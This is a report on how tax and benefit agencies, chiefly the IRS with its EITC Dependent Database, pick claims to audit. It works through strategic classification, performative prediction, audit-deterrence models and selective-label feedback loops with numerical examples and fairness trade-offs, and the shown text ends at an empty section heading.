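# Fraud and audit-selection models in tax and benefits: gaming, feedback loops and unequal burdens

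## How tax and benefit agencies decide whom to check

Tax and benefit agencies rely largely on what people tell them to decide how much to collect or pay out. A worker tells the tax office what she earned and which children live with her, and an unemployed person tells a benefit office about savings, rent and a partner. In this report, a claimant is anyone who claims a benefit or tax credit, honestly or not. Agencies have enough staff to check (audit, review or investigate) only a small share of what claimants report. They therefore use a selection model, which may be a list of rules, a statistical formula or both, to give each claim a risk score, and they check the highest-scoring claims first.

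The best-documented case is the auditing of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. Congressional auditors have described the selection software in detail, and the IRS also audits a random sample of returns, which outsiders can use as a baseline for evaluating its choice of whom to audit.

### The credit and its rules

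The EITC supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It became law on March 29, 1975, according to the IRS's *Agency Financial Report 2025*, and has grown into one of the government's largest anti-poverty programs. The credit rises with earnings up to a maximum, levels off, then falls to zero as income grows further. It is refundable, so when the credit exceeds the tax a worker owes, the IRS pays the worker the difference. These payments totaled $66.0 billion in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September.

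Most of the money from the earned income tax credit goes to workers with children. For tax year 2025, the maximum credit was $649 for a worker with no qualifying child and $8,046 for a worker with three or more. A qualifying child must pass tests of relationship, age and residence. Sons, daughters, stepchildren, foster children, brothers and sisters can qualify, as can their descendants, such as grandchildren, nieces and nephews. The child must be under 19, or under 24 and a full-time student, or permanently and totally disabled. The child must also have lived with the claimant in the United States for more than half the year, so a father who pays for everything his son needs still can't claim him if the boy spent most nights elsewhere. Only one person may claim a given child, and tie-breaking rules apply when two people in a household could.

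Employers report wages to the IRS, but no third party reports where a child lives. The US Treasury's yearly statement on payment accuracy, *Department of the Treasury* (2026), attributes most of the overpayment to the IRS's reliance on what taxpayers say about themselves, since the data that would confirm it either do not exist or arrive after the IRS has processed the return. Wielk (2024), an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, also blames the complexity of the credits and unscrupulous paid preparers. A grandmother who miscounts the months a child lived with her and a man who falsely claims a cousin's child fill in the return the same way. The IRS audits these claims but also encourages eligible workers to make them. In January 2026 it launched its annual EITC Awareness Day campaign to reach those who might otherwise miss the credit (IRS, 2026).

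Official statistics do not separate the grandmother from the cousin either. They count improper payments, meaning payments that should not have gone out or that went out in the wrong amount, through fraud or honest error alike. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, gave an overall rate for refundable credits of 26.5 percent in 2025, about $28.1 billion, against 21.9 percent in 2024. Treasury's estimates for fiscal year 2026 are newer and cover four credits:

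| Refundable credit | Total paid | Estimated improper | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $70.6 billion | $22.7 billion | 32.2% |
| Additional Child Tax Credit | $34.3 billion | $5.4 billion | 15.6% |
| American Opportunity Tax Credit (education) | $4.9 billion | $1.7 billion | 33.8% |
| Net Premium Tax Credit (health insurance) | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 33.3% |

Together, these come to $30.8 billion out of $112.8 billion, or about 27 percent. Nobody knows how much of it is fraud. In the same cycle, Treasury reported $88.29 million of confirmed fraud across the whole department, which excludes fraud that investigators suspected but never proved. The IRS can ban people for two or ten years from claiming a credit if their claim was reckless, intentionally wrong or fraudulent. In the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026, it imposed nearly 500 bans and completed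 audits of nearly 69,000 returns with refundable credits, or about one ban for every 140 audits. The low number of bans is weak evidence of honesty, because short audits by mail rarely include the work needed to prove intent. But it does mean the IRS treats nearly all the wrong claims it finds as simple errors.

### One return through the Dependent Database

Most IRS audits of refundable credits begin in the Dependent Database, an automated system that dates from 2001. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, is the fullest public account of the system. Suppose a warehouse worker files her return in February and correctly claims the earned income tax credit (EITC) for a nephew who moved in with her the previous March.

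Before a tax return arrives, the IRS has already decided how many audits of each kind it will open that month. A planning tool makes projections from the results of past audits, within the limits of available staff hours and the number of suspicious returns. Planners can set it to favor protecting more money, opening fewer audits that change nothing, finishing audits faster, or getting more replies from taxpayers. In recent years they have given priority to protecting money.

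The system then compares the return with two outside sources. One is the Federal Case Registry, a record of child-support orders and custody that may cover a child whose parents divorced or who receives public assistance. The other is Kidlink, a Social Security Administration file that links newborns to their parents and generally covers children born after 1998. Because Kidlink links children only to their parents, it cannot confirm an aunt's relationship to a child. If the boy's mother received public assistance while he lived with her, the registry may still list him in her household.

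The program then applies its rules, which flag the aunt's return. Some rules check for a Social Security number that appears on two returns, and others check filing status, types of income or the size of the credit. The program automatically flags a return if an outside record contradicts the information on it about a child, and is less likely to flag it if the record agrees.

A separate model scores the flagged returns. From 2009 until 2024 the IRS used one that its staff had built by mining old audits for patterns. It had 44 rules that predicted a change to the return, each with a confidence value. A return's score combined the number of rules it triggered with the total of their confidence values. In 2024 the IRS replaced this model with a newer machine-learning model that had picked largely different returns in a pilot.

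The program removes returns the IRS has already chosen for other reasons, sorts the rest from highest score to lowest, and selects from the top until it fills the planned workload. Whether the aunt is audited therefore depends on her score, everyone else's scores, and how many examiners the IRS has that month.

She gets a letter, because the IRS conducts all audits of this kind by mail, as correspondence audits. Most take place before it pays the refund, and it freezes the refundable part of her money until the audit ends. To get it, she has to show that the boy is her nephew and lived with her. For an aunt, that can mean providing several birth certificates, plus school or medical records with the right address and dates.

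If the taxpayer's documents satisfy the examiner, the audit ends with no change and the IRS releases the refund. The IRS tries to keep the share of audits that end this way, called the no-change rate, low because it reasons that a low rate means few compliant people were audited. In a default audit, the taxpayer sends nothing or too little, and the IRS closes the case against them and keeps the credit. GAO reports that between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of Dependent Database audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond. In fiscal year 2023, taxpayers did not respond in about 60 percent of default audits, and most of the others involved a reply that the IRS found insufficient.

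When a taxpayer with a frozen refund doesn't reply and the audit closes by default, the IRS records the result as a "change", just as it does when an examiner reads the documents and finds the claim wrong. Officials told GAO that some of the people who never reply are probably eligible, but said past research did not suggest there were many. If the aunt had moved again and the letter had gone to her old address, her audit would be recorded as if an examiner had found her claim wrong.

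### Operational audits and research audits

The aunt went through an operational audit, which the IRS opens when a return looks likely to contain errors. The IRS also conducts research audits under its National Research Program. It selects returns for these at random from the whole population, but samples some groups more heavily. Examiners cover more of the return than in a mail audit about one credit, and statisticians weight the results to estimate how much error all returns contain.

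Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, audits the 1,000 with the highest scores and corrects 900 of them. It now knows that most of those 1,000 claims were wrong, but not how many of the other 99,000 are wrong or whether auditing a different thousand would have produced more money. It can find out only by auditing a random sample, which means checking people it has no reason to suspect and using examiners who could have worked on riskier returns.

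The improper payment rates in the table are based on research audits. These take years to finish, so each year's rate describes returns that people filed several years earlier. The increase from 21.9 to 26.5 percent is therefore poor evidence about how claimants behaved in 2025.

Benefit agencies work in a similar way but use different records. They compare claims with payroll data, bank details, addresses and other people's claims, and send any mismatches to a caseworker or an investigator. Sometimes they suspend payment in the meantime. A tax credit arrives once a year as a lump sum, but a claimant may need a suspended benefit to pay next week's rent. Many agencies also check a random sample of claims. US states review randomly chosen food-assistance cases every month, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions samples claims to estimate fraud and error.

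### What to look for, how to predict it, what to do about it

Arguments about selection models often run together three decisions that an agency can make separately.

An agency has to choose a target, the quantity its model is built to find. The IRS could look for overclaimed credits or for all unpaid tax, which involve very different amounts of money. *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*, from the Washington budget research group CRFB, cites an IRS estimate of roughly $600 billion for the 2022 tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, and notes that improper payment figures leave most of it out. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the federal loss from tax fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Even if all improper EITC payments were fraudulent, they would total less than a fifth of the low end of that range. Within the credits, the agency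 must also choose whether to predict the chance that an audit changes something or the amount it changes. A model built to predict the chance will rank a near-certain $200 error above a probable $5,000 one. The choice affects who is audited, and it bears on the racial disparity in audits that researchers have estimated.

Prediction is the technical part. Agencies choose which records to use and whether experts write the rules or an algorithm learns them from past cases. Most discussion of AI is about this part. A more accurate model finds more of whatever its builders set as the target, even if they chose the wrong target.

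An agency must also decide how to handle a flagged claim. It can freeze the money, pay first and check later, request one document, or write to say that something looks odd and invite a correction. The score doesn't determine which option it chooses, so an agency could treat claimants far more gently without changing the system that flags them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in most IRS systems for compliance and fraud, an official reviews the model's output before deciding whether to pursue a case. It also found two systems that act without prior review, one of which pauses a refund when a return shows signs of identity theft, with human review afterwards.

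### The IRS after the 2025 cuts

GAO counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 the IRS reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The public can see only part of the list because the IRS classed 65 of the uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research.

The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes a 25 percent fall in the agency's workforce. The research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, and the team that governs AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Officials told GAO that one model for ranking returns might never be used because the program might no longer have people to do the audits. They also expected that, with fewer audits, they would have too few results to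 train new models or retrain old ones after a change in tax law.

Tax revenue has not fallen so far. Cohn (2026), in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*, reported $5.3 trillion for fiscal year 2025, up 13.2 percent from 2023 and a record before adjusting for inflation. The IRS counted $93.8 billion of that as enforcement revenue, which includes overdue tax it collected as well as audit proceeds. Most tax is paid without any enforcement action, so total revenue is a poor measure of how the cuts affected auditing.

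GAO's 2022 study of audit rates by income found that the IRS audited 0.25 percent of individual returns for tax year 2019, down from 0.9 percent for 2010. Over that decade, the IRS generally audited people with higher incomes more often than people with lower ones, but it audited people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often than the average taxpayer. IRS officials told GAO that EITC audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do many of them, and that they are needed because the credit has a high rate of improper payments. Treasury concedes in *Internal Revenue Service - Earned Income Tax Credit* that auditing so many lower-income people can give taxpayers a poor impression of how the IRS treats them.

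### Three difficulties

Picking claims by score differs from an ordinary forecasting problem because people change their claims in response to how the agency selects them, the agency never learns the truth about some claims, and mistakes harm some people more than others.

People and their tax preparers learn which entries lead to a letter from the agency or a larger refund, and some change what they report. Others change how they live or work, or stop claiming money they are owed. A rule that worked well on last year's returns may work badly on this year's because people have responded to it.

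Agencies learn whom to check from the results of their earlier checks. The IRS built its scoring model from past audits, mostly of returns that earlier rules and scores had picked. It has few results for the kinds of return it seldom audits. It also records an unanswered audit letter as an error found.

Auditing a correct return can also burden the taxpayer more than the IRS. The agency loses some of an examiner's time, but for a single parent of three who earns $20,000 a year, the credit frozen during the audit can equal about two-fifths of annual wages.

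## Theory: what happens when the people being scored respond

Standard machine learning assumes that a model will be used on cases like those it was trained on, which stops being true when claimants change their reports in response to a selection model. Economists have modeled tax evasion since the early 1970s as a gamble on not being audited. In the 2010s, computer scientists began studying a related problem called strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort to get a better result from a published rule. Each field mostly left out the other's subject, and work that combines audits with scoring models is fairly recent.

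### Choosing a report to fit a known rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. An institution first publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects each case. A person with features x can then present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), the value of the outcome minus the cost of the change. The institution wants to classify x correctly but sees only y. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in the home, which predicts success until parents start acquiring books that nobody reads to get their children admitted.

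Suppose a benefit agency checks every claim that scores above 70. Avoiding a check is worth $300 to a claimant, and a skilled preparer charges $30 a point to lower a score by presenting the same facts differently. A client whose claim would otherwise score 78 pays $240 and comes out $60 ahead. At 80 she breaks even (assume she still pays), and at 81 she is better off being checked. So the preparer's clients can avoid a check if their claims would otherwise score up to 10 points above the cutoff.

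Call the score a claim would get without any gaming its original score, and suppose the agency wants to check exactly the claims with original scores above 70. If it sets the line at 70, clients with original scores of 71 to 80 all lower their scores to 70 and avoid a check. If the agency knows what gaming costs them, it can lower the line to 60. Clients with original scores of 61 to 70 then pay to get down to 60, while those at 71 and above can't afford to. The agency checks exactly the people it meant to check, but clients it never wanted to check have each paid between $30 and $300 to avoid being checked.

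Hardt and colleagues look for this solution, the best rule for an institution that moves first and foresees the response. They showed how to compute a nearly best rule quickly when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change is a value attached to the end point minus a value attached to the starting point, or zero if that is negative. A fixed price per point has this form. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no fast algorithm can find even a locally best rule, one that no small change improves, unless two classes of problem that most theorists think are different are in fact the same.

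A more immediate problem for an agency is that it doesn't know what gaming costs people. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only roughly right. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. That is encouraging on accuracy, but extra expense for spammers is not a concern, as it would be for taxpayers and benefit claimants.

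### Retraining after people have moved

An agency that doesn't know the costs can retrain its model on each year's results to try to catch up. Suppose for now that every claimant uses the skilled preparer, that each whole-number score has the same number of claims, and that the agency eventually learns the truth about every claim.

With the line at 70, claims with original scores from 70 to 80 pile up at 70. The agency wants to check ten of those eleven scores, so retraining lowers the line to 69 to catch the pile. The next year's pile forms at 69, and the line keeps falling until it reaches 65, where the pile holds original scores from 65 to 75. The agency wants to check only five of those eleven, so lowering the line again appears to add more errors than it removes. Retraining stops at 65 and leaves claims with original scores from 71 to 75 unchecked, although a line at 60 would make no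 errors.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of models that alter their own data. Write θ for a model's settings, which in the example is just the position of the line. Z is one case, made up of features X and an outcome Y. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population of cases that appears once the institution uses the model θ. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on case Z. Performative risk is the average loss on the data the model itself brings about:

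PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A stable model only has to do at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produced, so retraining returns the same model. In the example, 65 is stable and 60 is both stable and optimal, but retraining from 70 never reaches 60.

Optimal models can also differ from stable ones by making predictions that are too extreme. In a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real link between feature and outcome, and ε is how far the prediction pushes the outcome. If both are 0.2, a model trained on data unaffected by predictions sets θ to 0.2, and retraining then gives 0.24, 0.248 and so on toward the stable value, μ/(1 − ε)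 = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. When X is +1, the optimal model predicts 83 percent and the true rate is 77 percent. It still has lower average loss than the stable model because more extreme predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Performative risk counts only prediction error, so a benefit agency could reduce it by using predictions that help cause the outcomes it suspects.

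Repeated retraining is sure to settle at a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is now defined more generally as the most the population can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The shift is the smallest average distance cases would have to move to turn one population into the other. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, so when γ is large, even small departures from the best settings raise the loss noticeably. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.4, at most about 1 percent of the original gap remains after five rounds.

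If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which every outcome is 0 when the model predicts ½ or more and 1 when it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In their credit-scoring simulation, ε is how easy it is to game the model. Applicants shift each feature they control by ε times the weight the lender puts on it, so easy gaming and heavy weights on what people report make a model less stable. Under the same theory, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. Neither guarantee covers the worked example, because its loss counts right and wrong checks around a hard threshold and so is not smooth.

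### Unequal costs

Most claimants don't have a preparer who can lower a score for $30 a point. Suppose a second group, equal in size to the first, pays $100 a point because its members have to work out for themselves what to change. They can escape only if their scores are no more than 3 points above the line. The agency can't tell who belongs to which group, so it must use the same line for both.

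| Line | Preparer's clients who escape, by original score | Others who escape | Others whom the agency checks by mistake | Scores with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 71–80 | 71–73 | none | 13 |
| 67 | 71–77 | none | none | 7 |
| 65 | 71–75 | none | 69–70 | 7 |
| 60 | none | none | 64–70 | 7 |

A cutoff of 60 is right for the preparer's clients and a cutoff of 67 is right for the others. With any cutoff between them, every error favors the first group or hurts the second. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* for any two groups where changing a report by a given amount is never harder for the first group than for the second. An institution that minimizes its errors mistakenly accepts unqualified people only from the first group and mistakenly rejects qualified people only from the second. This holds even if the institution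 knows exactly how hard it is for each group to change its reports.

The last column of the table matches another of their results. When costs rise linearly, the groups are the same size, scores are evenly spread and both kinds of error count equally, the institution has no reason to prefer any cutoff in the range. An agency that judges its model by accuracy alone would therefore find 60 and 67 equally good, even though the mistakes at 67 are missed checks on people who can pay to avoid them and the mistakes at 60 are unnecessary checks on people who can't.

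Helping the second group lower their scores can leave them worse off. Suppose the agency covers half of their costs, so they pay $50 a point and can escape from up to 6 points above the line. The agency can now lower the line from 67 to 64 without checking any of them by mistake, which cuts its errors from seven scores to four. But a member of the second group with an original score of 68 used to pay $100 to avoid a check and now pays $200. One at 66 used to pay nothing and now pays $100. The preparer's clients also have further to go, and those from 75 to 77 no longer escape. Only the agency gains. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and found that in many of them everyone involved would have preferred a world without gaming. The result concerns help with lowering a score, which the agency then cancels out by tightening the rule. It is not an argument against free tax help that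 gets honest claims right the first time.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost to people who deserve a good outcome of getting it. They proved, under fairly general assumptions, that an institution always increases this burden when it gains accuracy by guarding against gaming. The most accurate rule also has the heaviest burden of any rule worth considering, so they recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and guarding against it fully. In the retraining example, a line at 65 is such a compromise, because it lets some people escape but a client with an original score of 70 pays $150 instead of $300.

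The social gap is the difference in burden between two groups. If one group's costs are κ times the other's, the gap is (κ − 1) times the burden on the better-off group, so it widens whenever the institution becomes stricter. In the example, κ is 100/30, or about 3.3. With the line at 60, a claimant with an original score of 68 needs to lose 8 points. This costs $240 with the preparer and $800 without, so the gap is $560.

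That figure overstates the harm, because nobody would pay $800 to avoid a check that costs $300. She would accept the check and end up only $60 worse off than the preparer's client. With one claimant from each group at every score from 61 to 70, the gap totals $3,850 by the measure of Milli and colleagues and $1,050 in money actually lost. The gap in money lost still widens as the line falls from 67 to 60, but much more slowly. Both totals also assume that a check costs everyone $300, which understates the harm if one claimant has savings and the other needs the refund for rent.

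A group can also bear a heavier burden when costs are equal, if its honest members start with worse scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the score required for a loan widened the gap in burden between the two groups at any assumed cost per point. The aunt whose claim went through the Dependent Database is in a similar position. Because she has no record to support her claim, she may start several points closer to a check than an honest mother.

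### Audits as a deterrent

In the examples so far, people hold back only because changing a report is expensive. But overstating how many months a child lived at home often costs nothing, and only the risk of getting caught deters people. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* reviews the standard model of that risk, which he and Allingham published in 1972.

A taxpayer has true income W, which the tax office can't see. She hides an amount e and pays tax at rate t on the rest. If she isn't caught, her income after tax is Y = (1 − t)W + te. With probability p the tax office catches her and charges a penalty rate f on the hidden amount in place of the ordinary tax, which leaves her with Z = (1 − t)W − (f − t)e. She chooses e to maximize (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z), where U is the satisfaction she gets from income. Hiding the first dollar saves t for certain and costs pf on average, so she evades some tax whenever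 t > pf. Her dislike of risk affects how much she hides but not whether she starts. More audits and higher penalties reduce evasion.

If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, everyone should hide some income unless the chance of detection is at least one half. Real audit rates are far lower than that, so the model seems to predict that almost everybody cheats. Sandmo gives several reasons why they don't. Employers report wages, so hiding them is pointless. People may think audits are far more common than they are. Some would feel ashamed if caught, or guilty even if they weren't, which acts like an extra tax on evasion. The first reason, employer reporting, doesn't apply to the EITC's residence test.

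In that model the chance of an audit is the same whatever the taxpayer reports. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, let that chance depend on reported income. Under their audit cutoff, the tax office audits only people who report an income below some level. Random audits never do better than a well-chosen cutoff, and when taxes and fines are fixed sums, cutoffs are the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

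If such a cutoff works, the people who report low incomes do have low incomes, and every audit ends with no change. The IRS tries to keep its no-change rate low, so a cutoff that worked perfectly would look like a failure by that measure. The whole burden of audits would also fall on honest people with low incomes, but the theory includes only the tax office's cost of auditing them.

A cutoff works only if the agency keeps auditing people it expects to find honest. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, asked what happens if the agency does not commit to this and audits only when it pays. Some people must then cheat for audits to be worthwhile. Suppose an audit costs $250 and brings in $2,500 in tax and fines when a low report turns out to be false. Auditing pays only if at least 10 percent of low reports are false. If fewer are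 false, the agency stops auditing and cheating becomes safe again.

The problem is worse when the agency runs out of auditors, because each extra false report lowers the chance that any of the others will be audited. In the version of the model with many taxpayers, a budget that is too small generally leads everyone who could gain from a false report to file one. The result is extreme because the model leaves out taxpayers' consciences and employers' wage reports. But it gives a reason to expect that the IRS's staff cuts could do more damage than the fall in audits alone would suggest.

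*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) adds a scoring rule to the problem. The agency knows some facts about each person from its own records, the person reports the rest, and anyone whose score passes a threshold gets a benefit. Without audits, the agency can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring everything people report, which it can't do for a credit that depends on where a child lives.

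With a limited number of audits, an agency leaves the least incentive to lie if it skips anyone whose claim its own records already prove, audits anyone whose report is impossible, and picks at random, with equal chances, among all the others who qualify. The chances must be equal because lying takes no effort in this model, so if some false reports were audited less often, liars would choose those. If the benefit is worth 1 and the fine is c, a liar gains 1 − (1 + c)φ on average, where φ is the chance of an audit. An agency that can audit 100 out of 1,000 unproven claims needs a fine of nine times the benefit to make lying unprofitable.

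Unlike ranking by risk, this policy treats the aunt and a man who falsely claims a cousin's child alike, because the records can't confirm either claim. It spreads the burden evenly among people with unproven claims, but a parent in the right database never faces it. The result holds when everyone who qualifies gets paid, as with the EITC. Estornell and colleagues found that the best policy is much harder to compute when a fixed number of homes or places goes to the highest-scoring applicants. Even in the simpler setting, calculating how much incentive to lie remains can be intractable with only two people.

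Audits also make honest people worse off when auditors get things wrong. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model an institution that chooses both its scoring rule and how often it verifies each item that people could fake. If verification discourages faking enough, the institution can safely use an informative item, such as self-reported assets, that it would otherwise have to ignore. They conclude that an agency should increase verification where one more audit would deter the group of would-be cheats most worth deterring, which may not be where the largest fraud is possible. With a uniform audit rate, it is usually best to tolerate some cheating because deterring the last few people costs too much.

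In their model, auditing is also useful only up to a point. Suppose a $1,000 benefit costs $200 to fake, and a person who is caught loses the benefit and pays a $4,000 penalty, for a total loss of $5,000. Faking stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 800/5,000, or 16 percent. Suppose also that auditors wrongly penalize honest claimants at 0.4 times the rate at which they catch cheats. Raising detection above 16 percent then penalizes more honest people without deterring any more cheats. Honest people stop applying once detection exceeds 1,000/(0.4 × 5,000), or 50 percent.

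A low chance of a heavy penalty can deter as well as a higher chance of a light one, since only the chance multiplied by the size of the penalty matters to a would-be cheat. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an institution that ignores the harm to wrongly accused people prefers heavy penalties and few audits, because audits cost money. If it takes that harm into account, it audits more and punishes less. Freezing a refund costs the agency almost nothing and acts as a penalty even if the claim turns out to be correct.

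### Secret rules and published rules

Agencies usually argue that publishing a selection model would tell people how to beat it. The worked example partly supports this. If the preparer's clients all believe the line is at 70 and the agency quietly moves it to 69, everyone who paid to get down to exactly 70 is checked, and the only new mistakes are checks on people whose original score was 70. The agency could not get this result with a published rule.

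Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution" because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes the institution makes, compared with full openness, by a factor that grows with how much weight people give to older versions. If that weight is 0.9, the factor can reach 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. How much harm secrecy does depends partly on how people choose between equally good responses. An open institution can suffer some of the same damage if people always choose the response that hurts it most.

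*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the extra error a gaming-resistant rule makes when people have to guess it. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive, which makes openness the better policy. The worked example shows how secrecy can add errors. An agency that sets its line at 60 expects clients with original scores of 61 to 70 to lower them. If the line is secret and these clients think it is at 70, they won't, and the agency will check all of them by mistake. An agency that has tightened its rule to allow for gaming therefore needs people to know where the line is, while secrecy is safest when the rule doesn't rely on anyone responding.

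An agency could also disclose its rule partially, by truthfully announcing a set of rules that includes the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing the most useful set is NP-hard when people can start with any beliefs about the rule, so no efficient general method is known for deciding how much to reveal.

Even when the agency keeps its scoring secret, some people can learn more about it than others. A preparer with several hundred clients sees which returns bring letters and can compare notes with colleagues, while the aunt sees one return a year. Milli and colleagues list unequal information among the reasons one group pays more than another to adapt. Their example is able students from poor families who don't apply to selective colleges even though financial aid would make them cheaper. If secrecy raises the price of a point from $30 to $40 for the preparer's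 clients and from $100 to $200 for everyone else, it reduces gaming overall but widens the gap between the groups from $70 to $160. Secrecy may still be worthwhile if gaming is common and the agency sets its cutoff with the second group in mind.

An agency can disclose how often it audits without disclosing how it chooses whom to audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that hiding the audit rate can't improve deterrence in their model, because they assume that people who don't know the rate guess too low. Sandmo cites evidence that taxpayers may guess much too high. If they do, people would learn from the published rate that evasion is safer than they thought. The case for openness is strongest for the list of documents that prove a child lived with a claimant, because publishing it makes an honest claim easier to prove without revealing how the agency scores claims.

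### Claimants who are confused or badly advised

All the models of gaming above assume that claimants know roughly how they score and choose the response that suits them best. Milli and colleagues say that people are unlikely to do this, and suggest that an institution tighten its rule gradually as people learn. The assumption matters most for the claimants whom a check would hurt most. If some claimants don't game their scores, a rule designed to counter gaming does the most harm to them. Suppose the second group in the example doesn't know that scores exist, and so never responds to them. With the line at 60, the agency then mistakenly checks everyone in that group who scores from 61 to 70, instead of from 64 to 70.

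A more basic gap in deterrence theory is that the condition t > pf applies only to taxpayers who choose how much to hide. A grandmother who miscounts the months her grandson lived with her isn't making that choice, so a larger penalty won't prevent her mistake. If the IRS is even roughly right to treat nearly all wrong claims as simple errors, the theory applies to a minority of them, and a clearer form or an early letter would correct many of the rest.

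In these models, audits also uncover the truth. Estornell and colleagues assume that they always do, and Sandmo notes that his model treats discovery as if it were conviction. But the result of a mail audit also depends on whether someone received the letter, understood it and could find the right papers. In the example with the $1,000 benefit, honest claimants lost audits 0.4 times as often as cheats did. For people who rarely manage to reply in time, the figure might be close to 1, and an audit rate that looks safe on average could then deter them from applying. They would stop once detection passed 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent, which is barely above the 16 percent that deters cheats.

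These models assume that whoever decides what to report also bears the risk, which isn't true when a dishonest paid preparer makes that decision. The preparer collects a fee when the return is filed, while the client faces the audit, the frozen refund and any ban on future claims. Some clients don't know what is on the return. Raising penalties on clients does little to deter the preparer unless clients can tell good preparers from bad ones. Penalties on preparers would target the person who made the decision, but the models don't include preparers, so they can't be used to work out how large those penalties should be.

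Performative prediction can accommodate people's confusion better than the other theories. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that it depends on how smoothly reports shift when the model changes, and assumes nothing about what people want. A population with many misunderstandings can still have a distribution map, which links each model to the data that results from using it. But Perdomo and colleagues require that map to stay fixed, so that the same model used in two different years would produce the same data. In practice, the map can change as preparers learn, tax software changes its questions, and Congress rewrites the credit. If an agency's model settles down after a few rounds of retraining, it may have reached a stable point, or the map may just have changed little that year.

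## Theory and simulation: models that learn from the agency's own past checks

A selection model can go wrong even if no claimant reacts to it. In the example where retraining moved the line from 70 to 65, the agency eventually learned the truth about every claim. Real agencies learn it only for the claims they check, and they used their own models to select most of those. Computer scientists call this problem selective labels, where a label is the true answer a model tries to predict. Banks have the same problem, because they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they make the loan.

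### Errors where nobody looked

Suppose an agency has checked thousands of claims from separated parents and none from grandparents. A model trained on those checks has detailed evidence of what a separated parent's wrong claim looks like, but its predictions for grandparents can rest only on what the two kinds of claim have in common. If a confusing new form then leads many grandparents to miscount the months a child lived with them, retraining won't reveal the errors, because the model still ranks grandparents low and nobody checks their claims.

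In the earlier example, the agency checked 1,000 of 100,000 claims and found 900 wrong, so the error rate among all claims could be anything from 0.9 to 99.9 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models. The data give only a range for a model's error and for the best trade-off any model could achieve. Any comparison of the two must use the same assumption about the unchecked cases for both.

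Retraining can make the gap worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example for lending that applies equally well to checks. In the version for checks, every claim is wrong. One in ten is of type A and the rest are of type B. The model has a single setting, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. Increasing θ raises the score of type A and lowers the score of type B by the same amount, and the agency checks claims that score zero or more. With any θ above zero, the agency checks only type A and finds all of those claims wrong, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The model then gives type B claims, nine-tenths of the total, the lowest probability of being wrong that it can. If the agency had known the result for every claim, retraining would have set θ to zero and given every claim even odds of being wrong.

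That model is so simple that whatever it learns about type A also determines its scores for type B. A more flexible model would not have this limitation, but its scores for type B would still depend on assumptions.

People can also drop out of the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies feedback loops by where they arise and whether they involve an adversary, gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a product that works badly for them. Similarly, a claimant who gives up on a credit after one bad audit drops out of the agency's data.

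### The urn model of runaway feedback

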